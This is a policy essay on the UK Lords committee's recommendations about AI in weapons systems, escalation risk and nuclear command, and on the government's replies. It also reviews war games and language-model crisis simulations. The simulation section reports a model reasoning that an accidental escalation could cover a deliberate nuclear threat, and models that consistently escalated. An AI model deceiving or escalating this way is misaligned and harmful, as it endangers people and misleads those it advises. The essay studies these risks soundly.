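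The lack of a crew can also make it easier for a state to stop escalating. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A state that attacks a drone therefore has to guess how much its opponent will value the machine, and the opponent may not know until the attack happens.

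Black told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that AI could reduce misunderstandings by helping a government understand an adversary's strategic culture, how its leaders make decisions and how they are likely to interpret a given move. It could also alert a government to signals the government was sending by accident. Bowman argued that software that searches satellite images for possible targets gives people more time to decide what to do about them, and that governments can use AI in war games to prepare for a crisis. Bowman's employer sells software for this kind of work, but the argument is sound, if limited.

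Both benefits come from analysis that people have time to read and question. They do not improve how a weapon that has 10 seconds to react interprets a withdrawal. A state could have excellent AI analysis and still lose control of an exchange between automated weapons, so the hopeful evidence and the warnings can both be right. Black said that escalation depended on the safeguards around a system as well as its speed.

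### Attacks that are hard to attribute

Ovink told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that military AI could lead to actions that are hard to attribute, risking misunderstanding and unintended escalation. Suppose an uncrewed boat damages a warship. It has no crew to capture, and its builders may have used parts that anyone can buy. If it steers itself, there may be no radio link to trace. The warship's government is under pressure to respond before it knows who sent the boat, and it may blame the wrong country.

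A state that expects to escape blame may also be more willing to attack. Boulanin said this could lower the threshold for armed conflict, but added that the problem applies to robots in general. A remote-controlled boat would raise much the same problem. AI makes it worse to the extent that it removes the operator's signal or lets more groups build such weapons.

Ovink gave a further reason for doubt. An enemy could deliberately mislead a weapon, much as a few changes to the stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software read it as something else. A third country might therefore provoke a clash between two others by deceiving one side's weapons. The victim would correctly identify the weapon's owner but be wrong about who was responsible.

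### The RAND war game

Payne's evidence for the danger of not knowing what an opponent has delegated to machines was a war game from *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players represented China on one side and the United States, Japan and South Korea on the other, in a future where China dominated the region and everyone had autonomous weapons. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed.

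The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China simply watched.
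3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
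6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. She said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", and that the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage.

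RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, it also distinguished between who decides and who is in danger. Escalation is less likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and the loss of a machine gives less reason for revenge. Japan and the United States fought roughly this way, while China had AI making many decisions and sailors at risk in the submarine. The Japanese and American approach was more cautious, but it left the initiative to China. Arden would face the same problem if it paused.

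The moves in the war game do not closely match Payne's account. He told the committee that the players escalated because they were unsure how much the other side had handed over to machines, and so had to strike first. Uncertainty about machines did matter, since the AI's blockade baffled the Americans. But no side in the published sequence attacked because it feared a sudden automated strike, and China did not react when Japan and the United States switched their defences to full autonomy. RAND's summary attributes the escalation to speed. The argument that there is pressure to strike first is reasonable, and Laird, who contributed to the study, made it in a separate article, but the war game is poor evidence for it.

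The game is also limited evidence for the effect of speed. Several steps were deliberate, including the opening cyberattack and the final missile strike, and the players might have taken them without any AI. Nobody played the same crisis with ordinary forces for comparison. It was a single tabletop exercise with imaginary weapons, and different players might have produced a different outcome. RAND called the study exploratory and asked for more games. It also recommended that planners evaluate how likely each new system is to cause escalation. The 2022 Defence AI Strategy did not require British officials to do this.

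### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have since replaced human players with language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, whether the crisis began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no specific event, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. A version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training, in which people score a model's answers, escalated the most.

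In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how machines think about threats, a question he had left open in 2023. He set the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 crises between invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither knew the other's action when choosing its own.

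Payne's software also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Only the model that had the accident received that information, so its opponent could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate attack. An accident could also lead to deliberate escalation, because the model that had it sometimes tried to exploit it. Claude's reasoning in one game was that its own accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

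At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is at most limited support for the witnesses' warnings about compressed decisions, because Payne's deadlines were turns after which a side would lose and did not test what happens when a player has only seconds to think. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, and Payne accepted that he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

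*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reported a different result. League and Dawson, two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the extra weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggested that games like Payne's may produce escalation because of the goals they set, whatever the models are like. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they could not say which difference between the studies mattered.

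The wording of a question matters too. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country receiving the advice and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Seven of the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. The models rarely recommended nuclear use itself. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers on escalation. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher, but it is the share of whole games with at least one nuclear strike, and in those games an opponent hits back over many turns.

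When Jensen and colleagues tested questions about escalation, all five answers to a question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Some disagreement was likely, because they used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options. The result still supports Ovink's 2023 evidence to the committee that repeated runs of the same test may not give the same result. A government with a copy of its opponent's model could not be sure of predicting the advice the opponent would receive.

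These experiments are most useful for judging what AI advisers might recommend, and are weak evidence of how states would behave. Air defence systems do not run on chatbots, and Payne wrote that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Real leaders have advisers, voters and their own lives to think about, and can leave a crisis unresolved, which a game with a winner discourages. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the case at hand. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

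Running a simulation thousands of times does not remove these faults, because the model has the same bias in every run. Researchers would need to compare the results with real decisions, and there are none from a nuclear war between states. Less severe incidents provide more evidence, such as those involving the Tornado in 2003 and the drones in 2016 and 2019. RAND suggested in 2020 that past accidents with autonomous systems could offer lessons about more advanced ones.

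## The warning on unintended escalation and the government's answer

Apart from its request about nuclear command, the committee gave the government one instruction on escalation, in Recommendation 18, from paragraph 149 of its report. The committee accepted that AI, including in autonomous weapon systems (AWS), could bring Britain and its allies "significant strategic benefits", such as stronger deterrence with non-nuclear forces. But it said the government "must not use AI-enabled AWS" in any way that might lead to "unintended increases in escalatory risk".

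The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) contains both the request and the answer. The ministry wrote mostly about what others might do with AI. It mentioned research on escalation but did not commit to limiting Britain's own use of AI weapons.

### What recommendation 18 would have required

The prospect of an immediate automatic reply may deter a state from attacking, but in a crisis it may also lead that state to fire first, for fear that the automatic system will mistake a patrol for an attack. The committee wanted the deterrence without the danger, but the recommendation does not explain how to achieve this.

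Taken literally, the limit is very strict. It applies to risk, so the government could break it without any conflict getting worse, and the word "could" sets a low threshold. In the invented example of Arden and Belmark, Arden's automatic rockets would clearly break the limit, but so would Belmark's interceptor, a defensive weapon that fired at a stray drone. A literal reading might therefore forbid the automatic missile defences that the ministry can best justify.

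In other ways the limit is narrow. It covers how Britain uses AWS but not which ones it develops or buys, and it excludes planning software that only advises a commander. Its exact scope would also be unclear without an official British definition of an AWS.

Under the committee's recommendation 17, the government must "demonstrate to Parliament" that it is defending the public against AWS in the hands of armed groups. Recommendation 22 uses the same words about legal reviews of AI weapons. Recommendation 18 does not ask the government to prove that it is complying, which made it easier for ministers to answer in general terms.

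The committee also gave the warning little publicity. The UK Parliament's public summary of the report lists four main proposals, on international regulation, nuclear command, a definition of AWS and human control. It discusses escalation only under nuclear command. The committee's press notice, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*, adds buying equipment to the key recommendations but also leaves out recommendation 18. Officials therefore had little reason to expect members to press them on it.

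### The requests about threats from others

Recommendations 15 to 17, which come just before it in the government's numbering, all concern what an enemy or an armed group might do to Britain.

The committee wrote in recommendation 15 that Britain was not doing enough to protect its systems from attack or to counter enemy autonomous weapons. It warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", presumably the mistake of planning as if only Britain had such weapons. The Ministry of Defence answered that it had already drawn attention to these dangers in its 2022 strategy and that "significant work" was under way on threats, resilience and countermeasures. It did not name a programme or say whether it agreed that existing efforts fell short. The ministry therefore partly accepted the criticism, since it recognised the risk but offered no evidence that its work was adequate.

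In recommendation 16, the committee concluded that armed groups could build AWS from commercial drones and freely available software. In recommendation 17, it asked the government to show that it was committed to "deterrence by denial", which means persuading attackers that they will fail instead of threatening to punish them afterwards. The committee also asked for ways to limit the spread of technologies that people could use to make AWS.

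The ministry answered by describing the Home Office's work against drones in Britain and promising to use export controls and existing treaties. These measures are relevant but do not address the specific problem. Police can stop many drones by jamming the radio link to the operator, but an autonomous drone may not need one. Export controls work best on specialised goods that few companies make, but the committee was worried about software that anyone can download. The government accepted this recommendation in part as well.

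In the same part of its reply, the ministry responded to recommendation 3, in which the committee encouraged the government to apply the Bletchley Declaration to defence. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed this statement on AI safety at a British summit in November 2023. The ministry considered the declaration "well aligned" with its own ethical principles, but promised only to "examine options" for applying it more explicitly when it next revised its AI policy.

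### Paragraphs 39 to 42

The Ministry of Defence answered recommendations 16, 17 and 18 together, in four paragraphs of about 320 words. The table goes through them in order.

| Paragraph | What the ministry wrote | Whose conduct creates the risk | What it commits the government to | Whether anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | AI brings opportunities and "significant strategic challenges" | Not stated | Nothing | No |
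| 39 | Adversaries and armed groups may use AI to worsen existing threats, and "misuse or misadventure" may create new ones | Other people's, and perhaps Britain's | Nothing | No |
| 40 | Officials are monitoring technology, studying security risks and looking for ways to reduce them | Not stated | Work already under way | Only if the government publishes it |
| 40 | The government is working with AI companies and civil society on safeguards and regulation | Mainly that of people who develop or use AI | Work already under way | Partly, because regulation is public |
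| 40 | Research and consultation will help it understand miscommunication and inadvertent escalation | Any state's, including Britain's | Understanding the risk | Yes, if it publishes the results |
| 40 | It is acting with international partners on "potentially destabilising effects" | Not stated | Unspecified action | No |
| 40 | It will use export controls and treaties to limit the spread of sensitive technology | States that supply armed groups | Using existing bodies "where appropriate" | Partly, through export rules and treaty records |
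| 41 | A Home Office unit leads on drone security within Britain | Armed groups' and other drone users' | Work already under way | Partly, through the unit's record |
| 42 | The unit helps police to detect, deter and investigate the misuse of drones | Anyone who misuses a drone | Work already under way | Partly, through police records |

About half of the response is about the drone unit. The only mention of escalation is the 18-word clause on research in paragraph 40. A person flying a drone over an airport is a matter for the police and is very unlikely to start a war between states. Paragraphs 41 and 42 are a reasonable answer to recommendation 17 but are irrelevant to recommendation 18. By answering the two together, the ministry made it harder to notice that it had given almost no answer to recommendation 18.

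"Misadventure" is the only word in paragraph 39 that might refer to a British mistake. English coroners use "death by misadventure" for a death caused by a deliberate act that unexpectedly went wrong, which is close to the idea of inadvertent escalation. The ministry probably did not intend this legal meaning.

The clause on research is more precise. The ministry wrote of "miscommunication and inadvertent military escalation at times of tension", and did not limit this to escalation by adversaries. The wording resembles Charles Ovink's evidence to the committee, which referred to "times of international tension", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. This suggests that whoever drafted the paragraph understood the kind of danger witnesses had described.

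But the ministry promised only to understand the danger, and only in "times of tension". A limit on how Britain uses AWS would also apply in calm periods, when governments decide what their weapons may do automatically, as the governments of Arden and Belmark did. Research would affect those decisions only if somebody had to take the results into account.

### What had changed since 2022

Much of paragraph 40 restated the strategy that the UK Government published in 2022. The government had already promised there to monitor technology and counter proliferation, and the paragraph's final sentence, on export controls and treaties, repeats whole phrases from the strategy. The reply added the collaboration with AI companies and described the research on escalation more clearly than the strategy, which contained only a general promise of studies.

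The ministry also left out its most useful promises from 2022, which were on codes of conduct, other confidence-building measures and talks with potential adversaries. Twenty months after making them, it did not report drafting a code or holding any talks, or explain why it had not. Its answer on escalation with non-nuclear weapons was therefore weaker than its existing policy.

The campaign group Drone Wars found little new in the reply, which its article *Proceed in Harmony* called "a public relations document". The group complained that Britain worked mainly with countries that already agreed with it and was not interested in dialogue with adversaries. The complaint about like-minded countries is largely fair, but the one about adversaries goes too far, because the ministry also wrote that it was encouraging other nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. Still, the lack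 of any plan to talk to adversaries about escalation supports the group's general point, although its article does not discuss escalation or recommendation 18.

### Did the ministry accept the concern?

A defender of the ministry could argue that it accepted the concern in substance. The ministry introduced this part of its reply as dealing with "potential escalation in conflicts", so it knew what the committee was asking about. It did not dispute that AI could cause escalation, and its own strategy had described how. It also cited research on the risk the committee had identified. It stated its disagreement with the committee about defining AWS, which suggests that its silence here was not a refusal.

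Also, no defence ministry would accept the exact wording, because almost any military deployment could increase the risk of escalation to some degree, even one meant to deter an attack. If the Royal Navy sends a ship with automatic missile defences to protect merchant vessels, it accepts a small risk of a mistaken shot to make an attack on those vessels less likely. A promise never to risk a mistaken shot would be foolish or insincere.

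The opposite reading is that the ministry turned a limit on British conduct into a statement about threats from others. The committee said what the British government must not do. In the ministry's answer, those who "may use AI" dangerously are "adversaries and non-state actors". No sentence in the four paragraphs is about how Britain will use AWS.

The text supports this second reading. When the Ministry of Defence agreed with the committee elsewhere in the reply, it usually said so. It said it "wholly agrees" that Britain must use its weapons in line with international humanitarian law, and it agreed "with the slight qualification" that operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. It could have answered recommendation 18 similarly, for example by agreeing to assess the risk of escalation before deploying an AWS and to accept that risk only for a stated military reason. That would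 have met the practical objection to the committee's wording while still limiting British conduct.

The defender is right that the research clause could cover British weapons, so the ministry did not ignore the subject altogether. But the committee asked for restraint and the ministry offered to study the problem, so Recommendation 18 is best classed as replaced with a different commitment. When the Lords debated the reply in April 2024, a former member of the committee was still asking whether faster analysis would "fuel escalation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

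### What became of the research

In March 2024, the month after the reply, the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a study from RAND Europe. The study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), covers the risks and opportunities that military AI creates for whole states. RAND published it in September, and the government put it on its website in October.

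The RAND study is the closest published match to the research in paragraph 40, but the connection is an inference. The government's web page for the study does not mention the reply. The ministry described the research as under way in February but did not commission this study until March, so it may have meant other work, possibly secret. The reply is the latest document from the ministry listed on the committee's page, UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee*.

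The study took one month. According to RAND's summary, the team reviewed about 200 publications, chosen from a list of 1,500, and interviewed more than 50 officials and experts. The lead author, James Black, was a witness at the committee's hearing in April 2023, and the team interviewed two other witnesses from that hearing, Kenneth Payne and Keith Dear. Because of this overlap, the study's agreement with the committee's witnesses is weak confirmation that they were right.

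Black and colleagues listed the effect of AI on escalation among ten priority issues. They repeated the witnesses' argument about not knowing what an opponent has automated, and they added several points:

- A government may strike first because it believes that AI has given attackers the advantage, even if that belief is wrong.
- It may also take too great a risk because it has overestimated a system that nobody has tested properly.
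- A state that attacks deliberately, for instance by sending a drone against a pipeline, could blame a malfunction. The victim would then have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the excuse was true.
- Governments in a crisis often slow their military movements to leave time for diplomacy, and fast AI-driven operations could make that harder.

Black and colleagues also reported some evidence that competing states overestimate each other's progress in military AI. Each state may be well aware of the obstacles its own forces face, yet assume that its rivals are more willing to reduce human control than they are. This raises a problem for the Ministry of Defence's reply, which said that potential adversaries were "unlikely to be as responsible" as Britain. That may be true of some of them, but a government that assumes it without good intelligence may hurry to automate its own forces,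 and its rivals may then do the same.

The study's advice was closer to the 2022 strategy than to the reply. Black and colleagues recommended confidence-building measures with competitors such as China, as well as with allies, to reduce the risk of escalation. On nuclear weapons, they suggested that states could show "unilateral restraint" by not deploying destabilising AI. This suggestion came closest to recommendation 18 because it concerns what a state does with its own systems. They also urged faster adoption of AI across British defence, which left the ministry with the same conflict between speed and caution that it had in 2022.

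If this was the promised research, the ministry kept its promise, though on a small scale. The study is a useful survey of how AI might cause escalation, but Black and colleagues stressed "deep uncertainty" about the effects of AI and expected to revise their priorities as evidence improved. They also excluded the effects of AI on the battlefield, except where these might add up to a strategic effect. This makes the study less useful for applying recommendation 18, because an air defence system firing at a stray drone is a battlefield event until a government retaliates. The study does not identify which British weapons should be barred from firing automatically, or in which places.

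RAND described the study as a first step, to be followed by work that would examine the issues in more detail and inform Britain's approach to other countries. A later RAND chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, discusses similar issues and recommends using both military strength and diplomacy to avoid "unintended escalation to interstate conflict". It is unclear whether the chapter grew out of the ministry's commission.

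## The call to ban AI from nuclear command and the government's answer

In recommendation 19, the committee asked the government to take the lead internationally in seeking "a prohibition" on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The ministry replied by repeating a commitment from its 2022 strategy to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control, however Britain used AI. Either policy would stop a machine from launching a nuclear weapon by itself. The prohibition would also keep AI out of the radars, computers and radio networks that inform a launch decision and carry it out, whereas the commitment allows AI in all of them.

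### What AI could do in nuclear command

A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would cover a great deal of equipment. Some estimates say American NC3 consists of more than 200 separate ground, space and air systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). Britain's arrangements are smaller, and the government keeps most of the details secret.

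According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain all see value in using AI in nuclear command to detect threats early, understand a situation and support decisions. All five also want to keep "humans-in-the-loop", though it is unclear how far they agree on what that means.

The table lists the three benefits Lord Lisvane named in April 2024 and the two parts of the system for which he named no benefit.

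| Part of NC3 | What AI might do | Benefit the committee's chair named | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tell missile launches from other heat sources and radar tracks | Better detection | The software reports an attack that is not happening |
| Intelligence analysis | Compare satellite images, intercepted messages and radar data | Analysts can cross-check sources more easily | A coincidence looks like preparation for an attack |
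| Advice to leaders | Summarise the situation, predict the enemy's response and list options | None | Leaders take a guess for a fact, or never see an option that the software left out |
| Transmission of orders | Find a working radio route when others fail | None | An order arrives late or not at all |
| Protection against cyberattack | Spot intruders and isolate infected computers | Better protection | The software mistakes normal traffic for an attack and cuts a link that leaders need |

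The committee's public summary on the UK Parliament website lists three general worries: somebody might hack an AI tool, somebody might tamper with the data it learned from, or users might read a statistical correlation as a fact. For example, a program might learn that a rival's missile units use their radios more before a launch, then raise its estimate of the chance of an attack when the units are only talking about a snowstorm. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that former military officials and others have warned that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions.

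A false order to fire is less likely than a false warning, at least in Britain, because a submarine's crew must authenticate the prime minister's order before firing, whereas there is no similar check on the briefings the prime minister receives.

False warnings have also happened before. Lord Stevens of Birmingham told the House of Lords in April 2024 that anyone who doubted the need for human control should look up Stanislav Petrov (Hansard, 2024). Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983 when satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

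In the same debate, the Earl of Erroll recalled a false alarm in the United States that somebody caught because it did not look right. He thought an AI system might have noticed the fault sooner, but said "it might have done the opposite". Both are plausible. Software can check thousands of readings for a faulty sensor much faster than a person can. But Petrov relied on a belief about how a war would begin, and a program trained only on sensor data could not check its readings against such a belief.

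### What Johnson and King told the committee

On 15 June 2023 the committee heard two witnesses on nuclear weapons. Christopher King headed the weapons of mass destruction branch of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. James Johnson lectured in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen and had just published the book *AI and the Bomb*.

Johnson and King both worried that leaders would have too little time to decide. Johnson told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that an American president has around 30 minutes to respond to a long-range Russian missile, and perhaps as little as 15 if it comes from a submarine. Detecting the launch, checking the warning and briefing the president take up some of that time. Johnson expected fast AI-enabled weapons to leave leaders even less time to deliberate or calm a crisis. King said that even where people kept control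 over the use of nuclear weapons, leaders needed accurate information and as much time as possible to decide. The ministry's commitment to human political control does not guarantee that leaders will have either the information or the time.

King was equally worried about AI in the hands of an attacker. He said somebody could use it to "spoof, hack or even deepfake" an early warning system into reporting a nuclear strike. The attacker might be a third country or a capable armed group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight. A government that believed it was about to lose its weapons might then use them while it still could.

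A ban on AI inside NC3 would not prevent such an attack, because the AI would belong to the attacker. King therefore wanted any agreement to prohibit interference with NC3 as well. Johnson also suggested banning attacks on these systems and on the satellites that supply them with information. The committee did not include the idea in recommendation 19. Other nuclear powers might have accepted it more readily than a ban on AI, because each would be asking its rivals not to interfere with its own warning systems.

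King was firmest about "pre-delegation", which means arranging in advance for a launch to go ahead without a further decision by the national leader. A state might do this so that it could retaliate even if an enemy killed its government. The Soviet Union built such a system in the 1980s, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. King accepted that pre-delegating launches to AI might strengthen deterrence for a while, but he thought it would make a launch by accident or misunderstanding more likely and called the idea "extremely dangerous".

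The evidence suggested that states would find a ban hard to police. Johnson compared AI with the material in nuclear weapons, which inspectors can find and measure. AI is mostly software, so a weapon that uses it may look exactly like one that does not, and its owner can change the code after the inspectors leave. Private companies develop much of the technology, for civilian as well as military use, so they would also have a stake in any negotiations. No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine the computers that control its weapons.

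Lord Mitchell pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, does not define a nuclear weapon. King said that this had not hampered enforcement. Johnson thought the lack of a definition had left loopholes, but noted that the treaty had still shaped policy around the world. The treaty's record is weak evidence that a ban on AI could work without a definition, because governments rarely disagree about whether an object is a nuclear weapon but could argue indefinitely about whether radar software counts as AI.

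King still thought an agreement was worth seeking. He said that if every nuclear-armed state accepted it, it would help to build confidence, even without being legally binding.

Baroness Hodgson of Abinger ended the hearing by asking each witness for one recommendation to the British government. King wanted Britain to work with other nuclear states on practical ways to reduce risk, including keeping nuclear launches under human control. Johnson asked for clearer guidance on how Britain would develop and use AI in NC3 and how this fitted with its "AI-free nuclear pledge". Britain had made no such pledge, since the 2022 strategy expressly allowed for AI in strategic systems.

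Neither of the two specialists the committee had questioned about nuclear weapons asked for a ban on all AI in NC3. Johnson had suggested a much narrower ban, on launches by AI. The committee may have taken its broader proposal from one of its written submissions.

### The American bill on autonomous launch

The Bishop of Coventry asked the witnesses about a bill in the United States Congress, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Johnson, it would bar federal spending on the launch of nuclear weapons by an automated system without "meaningful human control". It would also write into law a policy the United States had already adopted in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

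Johnson first set out the case for the bill, arguing that a decision to use nuclear weapons required judgement and discretion that AI lacked, and that a person should bear the legal and moral responsibility for it. Johnson added that an automatic system could not apply the legal rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians and on proportionate force, and that if the United States built one, its adversaries would probably do the same.

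Opponents argued that the bill reflected an exaggerated fear of machines like Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and would weaken deterrence by obstructing efforts to process data faster. They also said that a president with 15 minutes to decide might need AI to make sense of the warning. Finally, they argued that Russia and China appeared to be adding AI to their own command systems quickly, and that if the United States had already given it up, it would have nothing to offer them in return for restraint. Johnson found this last argument "quite reasonable and persuasive".

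However, the first two objections largely do not apply to the bill as Johnson described it. The bill concerned launches without human control, so the armed forces could still use AI to process radar data and the president could still consult the results. The bargaining argument is also weak, because the United States had already renounced automatic launch as a matter of policy.

The objections about data and time are much stronger against recommendation 19, which would remove AI from warning and analysis as well. The bargaining objection is no stronger, because the committee wanted an international ban, under which Russia and China would have to give up the same uses as Britain.

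The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee never put these arguments to ministers in public. On 7 September 2023 it questioned James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, along with Paul Lincoln and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command. None of the 26 numbered questions in the published transcript is about AI in nuclear command. Cartlidge mentioned the nuclear deterrent only in passing, as an example of a new weapon that Britain had developed while complying with international law. Members may have asked about NC3 in their private briefings, but they recommended a ban without asking a minister on the record whether Britain used AI in these systems or why it might want to.

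### Recommendation 19 and paragraph 43

The government answered recommendation 19 in three sentences, in paragraph 43 of its reply. The Ministry of Defence restated the commitment to human political control, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It said that Britain was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment and would continue to take part in international dialogue on "crucial AI-related strategic risks". It did not say whether it supported a prohibition, give a reason for not seeking one, or respond to the committee's worries about hacking, corrupted data and misread correlations.

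The table compares the two policies, taking the committee's words literally and assuming that the prohibition had come into force.

| Use of AI | Prohibition on AI in NC3 | Human political control |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides whether a radar track is a missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software estimates from intelligence how likely an attack is | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software guards the command network against hackers | Forbidden | Allowed |
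| Software recommends a nuclear strike and the prime minister approves it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The prime minister orders in advance that software should fire if London is destroyed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Software fires without any order from the prime minister | Forbidden | Forbidden |

It is unclear whether an order given in advance would count as human control, because the letters of last resort are also advance orders, though a submarine commander has to carry them out. If software did the commander's job, a government could claim that an elected leader had made the decision. The ministry's phrase "at all times" suggests that control must last until the launch, which would rule out such a system. No minister has proposed one, but the ministry could have settled the matter by promising that a person would carry out every launch.

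The row about a recommended strike matters more in practice. If the software reports an attack, estimates the casualties, ranks three responses and gives the prime minister four minutes to choose, the prime minister still has the final say and the ministry has kept its promise, but the software has shaped nearly everything the prime minister knows about the situation.

The committee asked the government to lead efforts towards an international ban, not to remove AI from Britain's own systems at once. Ministers could therefore have accepted the recommendation and kept any AI they had until other states agreed to a ban. But they would have had to say publicly that they eventually wanted AI out of nuclear command, which is awkward for a ministry that may want to use it.

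Recommendation 19 is therefore best classed as replaced with a different commitment. The ministry kept the idea of persuading other nuclear powers but changed what Britain would persuade them to do.

### A warning system with invented numbers

A leader can keep full control and still depend on a machine, as this example with invented figures shows. A country with nuclear weapons uses AI to watch for missile attacks. Each year, its sensors record 1,000 harmless events that could be mistaken for missiles, such as space launches, forest fires and meteors. The software wrongly reports an attack in 0.1 per cent of these events, and it almost never misses a real attack. The chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000.

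- False alarms: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 a year.
- Real alarms: 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001 a year.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.0001 ÷ (1 + 0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000.

Over 10,000 years, the country's leaders would hear about 10,000 false alarms and one real attack. Almost every alarm would be false, even though the software is right about 99.9 per cent of harmless events, because real attacks are so much rarer than its mistakes.

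If a screen shows an attack with "99.9 per cent" beside it, a leader who takes this for the probability that missiles are coming overestimates the danger by a factor of nearly 10,000. Human political control is intact, since nobody can launch without the leader's order, but the leader may still give that order because they misunderstood the number.

Experienced officers would know that alarms are usually false and would probably say so, but that is harder in a crisis. Suppose relations with a rival become so bad that the chance of an attack in the coming month is 1 in 100. In that month the sensors record about 83 harmless events and the software produces 0.083 false alarms on average. An alarm now has about a one in nine chance of being real (0.01 ÷ 0.093). The software has not changed, but officers can no longer dismiss its warning as routine. How seriously they should take it depends on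 their estimate of the rival's intentions, which may have come from other AI.

A second warning system would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In that case, both would wrongly report the same event only about once in 1,000 years, and in a normal year a double alarm would have about a one in eleven chance of being real. But developers might train both systems on the same simulated attacks, and the systems might then make the same mistakes. If they always did, a double alarm would inspire more confidence than a single one without being any more reliable.

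The developers would have little choice but to use simulations, since no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. Copinger-Symes told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the ministry might have too few pictures of enemy tanks in deserts or jungles, and might have to create artificial ones to train its software. This is a milder form of the problem, because the ministry can at least test a tank detector on real tanks. Copinger-Symes agreed with Lord Browne that it was impossible to eliminate bias completely.

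Older warning systems also produce false alarms, as Petrov's did, so these figures are not an argument against AI in particular. If AI cut the error rate to a tenth, the invented country would have one false alarm a decade instead of one a year. Its leaders need a tested error rate, a second source that does not share the first one's faults, and enough time to consult it. A promise of human political control provides none of these, and a ban on AI would not guarantee them.

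### Lord Lisvane's verdict

Lord Lisvane was not satisfied with the ministry's answer. In the April 2024 debate, he said that the government accepted the need for human control in NC3 but did "not commit to removing AI entirely", according to Hansard. Because the consequences could be "potentially apocalyptic", he thought the government should at least lead international efforts towards a prohibition, as the committee had asked.

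His summary credited the ministry with a broader promise than it had made. The ministry had promised to keep human control of the weapons, but it had made no promise about the systems that warn, analyse and advise.

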